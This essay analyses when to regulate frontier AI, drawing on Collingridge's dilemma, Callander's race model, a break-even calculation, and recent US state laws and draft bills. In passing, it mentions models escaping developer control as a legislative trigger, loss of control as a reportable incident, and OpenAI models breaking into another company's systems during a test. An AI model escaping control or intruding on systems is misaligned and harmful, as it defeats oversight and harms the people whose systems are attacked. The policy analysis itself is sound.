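David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can steer it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around the technology, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

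Taken literally, this means that nobody can ever control a technology in time. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the claim with four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds it too strong. Limits on car exhaust came only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but regulation caught up because scientists understood the pollutants and could measure them. Accidents in nuclear power and aviation are harder to predict, yet both industries have trained operators and layers of backup, and almost nobody opposes strict safety rules for them. Governments have also paused risky research, such as experiments that made flu viruses more transmissible, because they fund much of it.

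Efforts to control technologies have been less successful where scientists discovered a new way of causing harm, where the danger depends on how people choose to use a product, and where one name covers many different activities. Parson puts AI in this last group. Frontier AI is probably easier to regulate than AI in general, because only a handful of companies train the largest models and regulators know whom to watch. But Parson adds that regulation that catches up late counts as a success only if nothing irreversible happens first, and nobody can promise that for AI.

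Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. He wanted decisions to be "corrigible", meaning that people can find a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and special infrastructure, a description that fits AI data centres well. He also thought that competition between companies or countries makes correction harder, because competitors focus on winning and stop looking at alternatives. Corrigibility matters for laws too, since an early rule is less risky if legislators can easily tighten, loosen or repeal it.

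### Callander's race

Steven Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, adds politics to the problem. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between a policymaker who is learning and an industry that is gaining power. The model has no equations. It rests on four assumptions:

- The policymaker wants a good rule but doesn't yet know what it should say.
- People learn about a technology's harms mostly by using it, so learning speeds up as the industry grows.
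- Growth also gives the industry political power.
- A powerful enough industry can block a rule or rewrite it in its own favour.

Companies enter the market before anyone knows what the right rule would be. As more people use the technology, the policymaker learns about its harms, while the companies gain money, employees and customers. The policymaker can pass the right rule only if they work it out before the companies become strong enough to block it.

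Slowing the industry's growth doesn't reliably help, because it also slows learning. Laboratory tests could help a regulator learn before the industry grows, but Callander thinks they reveal little about a technology's effects on society. That is probably true of jobs but less true of hacking, because Anthropic knew that Mythos was unusually good at hacking before it released the model widely.

In Callander's account, how much political power an industry gains from its market size depends on how many voters it can deliver and where they live, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money it spends. The cryptocurrency industry worries him because it used its wealth to become the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

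The race can also affect the technology itself. The first companies in a market are the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their methods. Later companies then have a reason to copy those methods, even if different ones would have worked better.

Callander proposes two ways to improve the policymaker's chances. Congress could protect regulation from the industry's influence by giving it to an independent agency, preferably a new one created before anything goes wrong. Overruling an agency takes large majorities in Congress, though the industry might capture the agency itself. Governments could also keep the sources of political power from concentrating in the same companies, for example by separating the firms with the most money from those with the most jobs and the most popular products. A divided industry would be easier to regulate, and its companies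 would have reasons to tell officials about each other's technology.

Events since 2023 only partly fit the model. The enormous growth of AI companies should have made binding frontier AI rules harder to pass, and Congress has still not passed any. But the states passed their frontier laws in 2025 and 2026, after most of that growth. By then the industry had more money but less public sympathy, and it had split, with Anthropic backing the Illinois bill while Leading the Future campaigned against regulation. These conditions are close to Callander's best case, although no government set out to create them.

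The new agency he proposes as a remedy would be hard to create, because the 60-vote rule that would protect it from Congress also applies to the bill creating it. The rule would not protect the agency from the president, since the Trump administration changed the AI Safety Institute's name and emphasis without a vote.

### A break-even calculation

Some simple arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose an early rule is worth b, and a better-informed later rule would be worth B. If nothing passes now, a later opening produces the better rule with chance q. If the early rule passes, legislators later upgrade it to the better one with chance r. Acting early is the better choice when

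b + r(B − b) > qB

With the invented values b = 3, B = 10 and q = 0.5, waiting is worth 5 on average and acting early is worth 3 + 7r. The two are equal when r is 2/7, or about 0.29. The break-even point depends heavily on how likely the later law is:

| Chance of a later law if nothing passes now (q) | Chance of an upgrade needed to justify acting early (r) |
|---|---|
| 30% | Any chance above zero |
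| 50% | 29% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 90% | 86% |

In every row the required r is lower than q. The reason is clearer if the condition is rewritten as

b(1 − r) + (r − q)B > 0

If the early law does some good, and passing it leaves the chance of a better law no lower than before, acting early is always better than waiting. Someone who wants to wait therefore has to believe that the early law makes the better one less likely. In the example, it would have to cut the chance from 50% to below 29%.

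This is why the dispute is about r. Most people on both sides would accept that a modest law does some good and that a better-informed one would do more. They disagree about whether the modest law is a first step towards the better one or a substitute for it. r is low if legislators think they have dealt with the problem or if a weak federal law overrides stronger state laws, and high if the law creates staff, evidence and a habit of legislating on the subject.

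Collingridge's worry about ignorance affects the value of b, because an early rule based on a mistake could do more harm than good. If b were −2, the break-even r would rise to 58%, and an early law would be worth passing only if it made the better law more likely.

### The case for acting now

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that followed the SB 1047 veto. They took no position on any bill, but they thought California had such a window at the time.

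Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as their main example. Its designers built the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were already warning about security in 1976, when one article reported 339 computer crimes from a single year. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the chance to secure the internet's foundations had passed by the time it became a commercial network with many kinds of owners.

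The example illustrates entrenchment well but is weaker evidence of a missed opening. In hindsight, better security would have been worth having, but it is harder to name a rule that officials could have passed in 1988, or to say how much it would have hindered a network whose openness helped it grow. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that developers can test AI models in isolation and have more control over their release.

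Political positions can harden as well as technical ones. In *Bridging the Gap*, written before ChatGPT, Stix and Maas (2021) warned that AI policy had a "closing window of opportunity" because ways of describing the problem, public perceptions and interests would gradually become fixed. The spread of "arms race" language, which they had already noticed, is an example.

Delay may also make the later law less valuable. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes this argument with a comparison to pandemics. Closing a border works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. If delay reduced the better rule's value from 10 to 6 in the example above, waiting would be worth only 3, the same as the early rule with no upgrade.

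The most forceful argument for legislating early is that a better law may not come later. Salib (2025), a law professor who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, made this argument in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. He was answering writers who agreed that AI might cause disasters but opposed both SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act because of vague terms, poorly resourced state enforcers and burdens on small companies. Salib replied that such objections apply to almost any law. If these bills failed, he expected worse law or none, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules and the average AI bill was "horrible". He also thought that the first state law carried little risk of a patchwork, and that Congress could still override bad state laws if they multiplied later.

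Eighteen months later, Congress had still passed no frontier safety law, so Salib was right to expect little from it in the near term. New York did enact one, the RAISE Act, though the version Governor Hochul signed was weaker than the bill Salib defended.

### The case for waiting

Lawmakers often don't know enough to write a good rule. Chinnu Parinandi, who studied early state AI bills, said on the Niskanen Center's podcast *Making AI policy* (2025) that lawmakers were working with "super incomplete information". They struggled to tell what the public wanted and only partly knew what companies wanted. He thought policymakers might catch up with AI as they had with renewable energy, where technology also outpaced policy at first.

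A weak early law can also block a stronger later one. The best example is in the same California report that urges policymakers to act while windows are open. After the US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, the first federal regulation required cigarette packets to carry one line saying smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, such as a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Bommasani and colleagues write that weaker federal regulation then preempted more assertive state efforts. The companies didn't reach their major legal settlement with the states until 1998.

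In the calculation's terms, b was small and preemption kept r low for decades. The same could happen with frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's SB 53 sets no minimum for a company's safety commitments. A developer could publish a framework stating that it does essentially nothing about severe risks, and could later drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Yet Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February 2026 that it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode stricter state laws, Illinois would lose its audit requirement.

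In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published two months after the SB 1047 veto, Leicht (2024) made the fullest argument that advocates moved too soon. Leicht wrote that the opening after ChatGPT had been too small for what safety groups attempted. They were asking for rules on dangers that didn't exist yet, which created two problems. First, they had to describe disasters vividly to justify strict rules, and officials might stop believing them when those disasters failed to arrive. Second, the rules would impose costs immediately, while hardly anyone would notice a benefit for years.

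Leicht also saw political damage. Safety advocates had acquired unpopular allies, and the fight over SB 1047 had brought together opponents who would organise faster next time. He would have used the first opening for government bodies that test models, such as the American and British safety institutes. They cost little, provoked little opposition and could build the credibility needed for later laws.

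He was partly concerned about bills that fail, which the simple calculation leaves out. Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of passing and r is 0.5, so that success is worth 6.5. Trying is still slightly better than waiting if a failed attempt leaves the later chance of a good law at 45%, but not if failure cuts that chance to 40%.

Leicht acknowledged that this view assumes AI will become dangerous gradually, with smaller accidents along the way. Someone who expects a sudden jump, or only one opening, should if anything have pushed harder.

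### Leicht's argument and the laws passed since

Leicht was right about several things. Trump revoked Biden's order within two months. Opponents did organise, through Leading the Future and the campaigns for a moratorium on state laws. The break-ins of 2026 were the sort of medium-sized harm he expected to raise concern without help from advocates.

The state laws are hard to reconcile with the claim that SB 1047's failure badly damaged the chances of later bills. California enacted SB 53 only a year after SB 1047 was vetoed, and Senator Scott Wiener's office describes New York's law as building on SB 53.

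Requirements for outside audits took longer to return. New York's legislators included them in the first version of the RAISE Act but removed them after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. California's legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. Illinois made outside audits mandatory in 2026. California then passed its own laws on independent assessors and AI auditors, a year after SB 53. These cases are the best evidence so far that a modest frontier law can be a first step, although Democrats controlled all three states and r might be much lower in Congress.

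Leicht thought, for example, that advocates had lost credibility on biological weapons because early studies found only limited risk. Six months later, Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that OpenAI expected its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. The warnings now look early rather than wrong, but that doesn't fully answer Leicht, since officials who stopped listening in 2024 may not have started again.

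The institutions he preferred have had a mixed record. By June 2026 the American institute had added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it still couldn't require anything of a developer.

Leicht could reply that the state laws are far milder than the "comprehensive" legislation he had in mind. He could also say that Congress might be more willing to act if there had been no fight over SB 1047, though nobody can check that. On the available evidence, his argument is stronger for federal politics, where AI safety became associated with Biden, than for the states.

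### Preparing between openings

Advocates can do useful work whether or not they favor legislating early. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone accepts that political interest will rise and fall. She suggests drafting regulation that has no chance of passing today, so that it is ready after a serious incident or a startling new capability. In the meantime, advocates can support measures that governments want for other reasons, such as better monitoring of AI progress and plans for cyberattacks on infrastructure.

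A blogger, gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gives three American examples of texts that were ready before a crisis:

- **The 2008 bank rescue.** Congress acted within days, starting from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had written months earlier.
- **The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks.** It followed the SolarWinds hack and drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the hack became public.
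- **The PATRIOT Act of 2001.** Officials already had surveillance proposals waiting, and these became the core of the law within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

All three cases are successes, so they can't show how often a prepared text goes unused. The texts also came from people inside government or close to it, as the blogger admits, which is discouraging for outside groups. The PATRIOT Act is also a warning that after an attack Congress may pass whatever is ready without examining it closely.

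The blogger therefore advises advocates to get to know the congressional staff who write bills, keep their proposals short, and circulate a clear description of the problem before anyone needs it. Companies already do this. By early November 2026, Anthropic had privately given members of Congress a complete draft bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Congress has made some preparations too. Lau and colleagues report that the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions, using members' contacts to find out what happened.

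Preparation raises both q and r, because a good text can serve as a new law or as an amendment to an old one. It also takes few resources compared with a failed bill. The main weakness of preparation is that drafts go out of date, particularly those that depend on technical thresholds.

### Rules designed for uncertainty

Legislators can raise the chance of an upgrade by writing a law that is easy to change, which is roughly what Collingridge recommended. Parson similarly concludes that if governments have to act before they understand a risk, they must be able to tighten or loosen the controls later. He would give more of that power to technically competent agencies, and accepts that this takes some decisions away from elected politicians.

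**Triggers** apply a duty only when a model or a risk crosses a threshold. Most frontier bills base the threshold on computing power, which is easy to measure but may stop being a good sign of danger. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers needed less computation than before to reach a given level of performance, and that models were improving through extra computation during use, after training. They advised lawmakers to make it possible to change the measure as well as the number. A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that they will stay just under SB 53's computing or revenue thresholds.

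Someone needs the power to change which models a law covers. Under the testing bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025, the energy secretary could suggest a new definition of the covered models, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This stops an administration from exempting companies it favors without Congress's approval, but it could make updating the definition nearly as hard as passing the bill. The bill also provides for later changes by requiring the department to write a roadmap for permanent oversight.

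Anthropic's draft uses danger as the trigger. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. A trigger like this won't go out of date as computing gets cheaper, but officials would have to prove a danger in advance, which Collingridge said they usually can't do.

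**Sunset clauses** end a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, both the audit duties and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Expiry would offer some protection against a repeat of the tobacco case, because states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. But the federal audits would end too, and if Callander is right, the vote on renewing them would come when the industry was stronger. Supporters of safety rules should therefore prefer a sunset clause that covers only the freeze on state laws.

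Reporting duties let officials learn without waiting for the industry to grow, which should help the policymaker in Callander's race. Voluntary disclosure probably won't be enough. Callander cites his work with a colleague showing that companies hoping to profit from AI have reasons to hide what they know about its harms, and that competition makes this worse.

Existing reporting duties may miss important events. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a major cyberattack or loss of control over a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses the attack on Hugging Face to argue that state laws may be poorly suited to such cases and that the European duty also has important limits. It predicts that similar incidents will go unreported unless regulators interpret the European law in light of its purpose. Broad definitions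 of an incident would produce more paperwork, but a reporting law that misses the year's most important break-in provides little useful information.

### The cost of slow start dates

A slow start weakens the case for acting early, because until a law's duties begin, it improves safety only through what companies do to prepare. Illinois's audits start almost 18 months after the governor signed SB 315, and the SAFE AI proposal has a similar delay. If the Illinois law would otherwise have had four years to work before an upgrade, the delay removes more than a third of its early value. In the invented example, b falls from 3 to about 1.9 and the break-even r rises from 29% to 38%.

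AI capabilities can change a lot in eighteen months. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that models generally couldn't complete programming projects that took several days on their own. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Evidence that models could help novices with chemical and biological weapons grew even in the three months between the March draft of the California report and the final version in June.

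There are good reasons for some delay. Salib discussed the objection that there might not be enough independent auditors for the RAISE Act, and California's register of AI auditors isn't due until 2029. Publishing a safety framework takes less preparation, especially for companies that already have one, and SB 53 took effect only three months after Newsom signed it. Legislators can give each duty its own start date, so that reporting and emergency powers begin within weeks and audits begin once qualified auditors are available.
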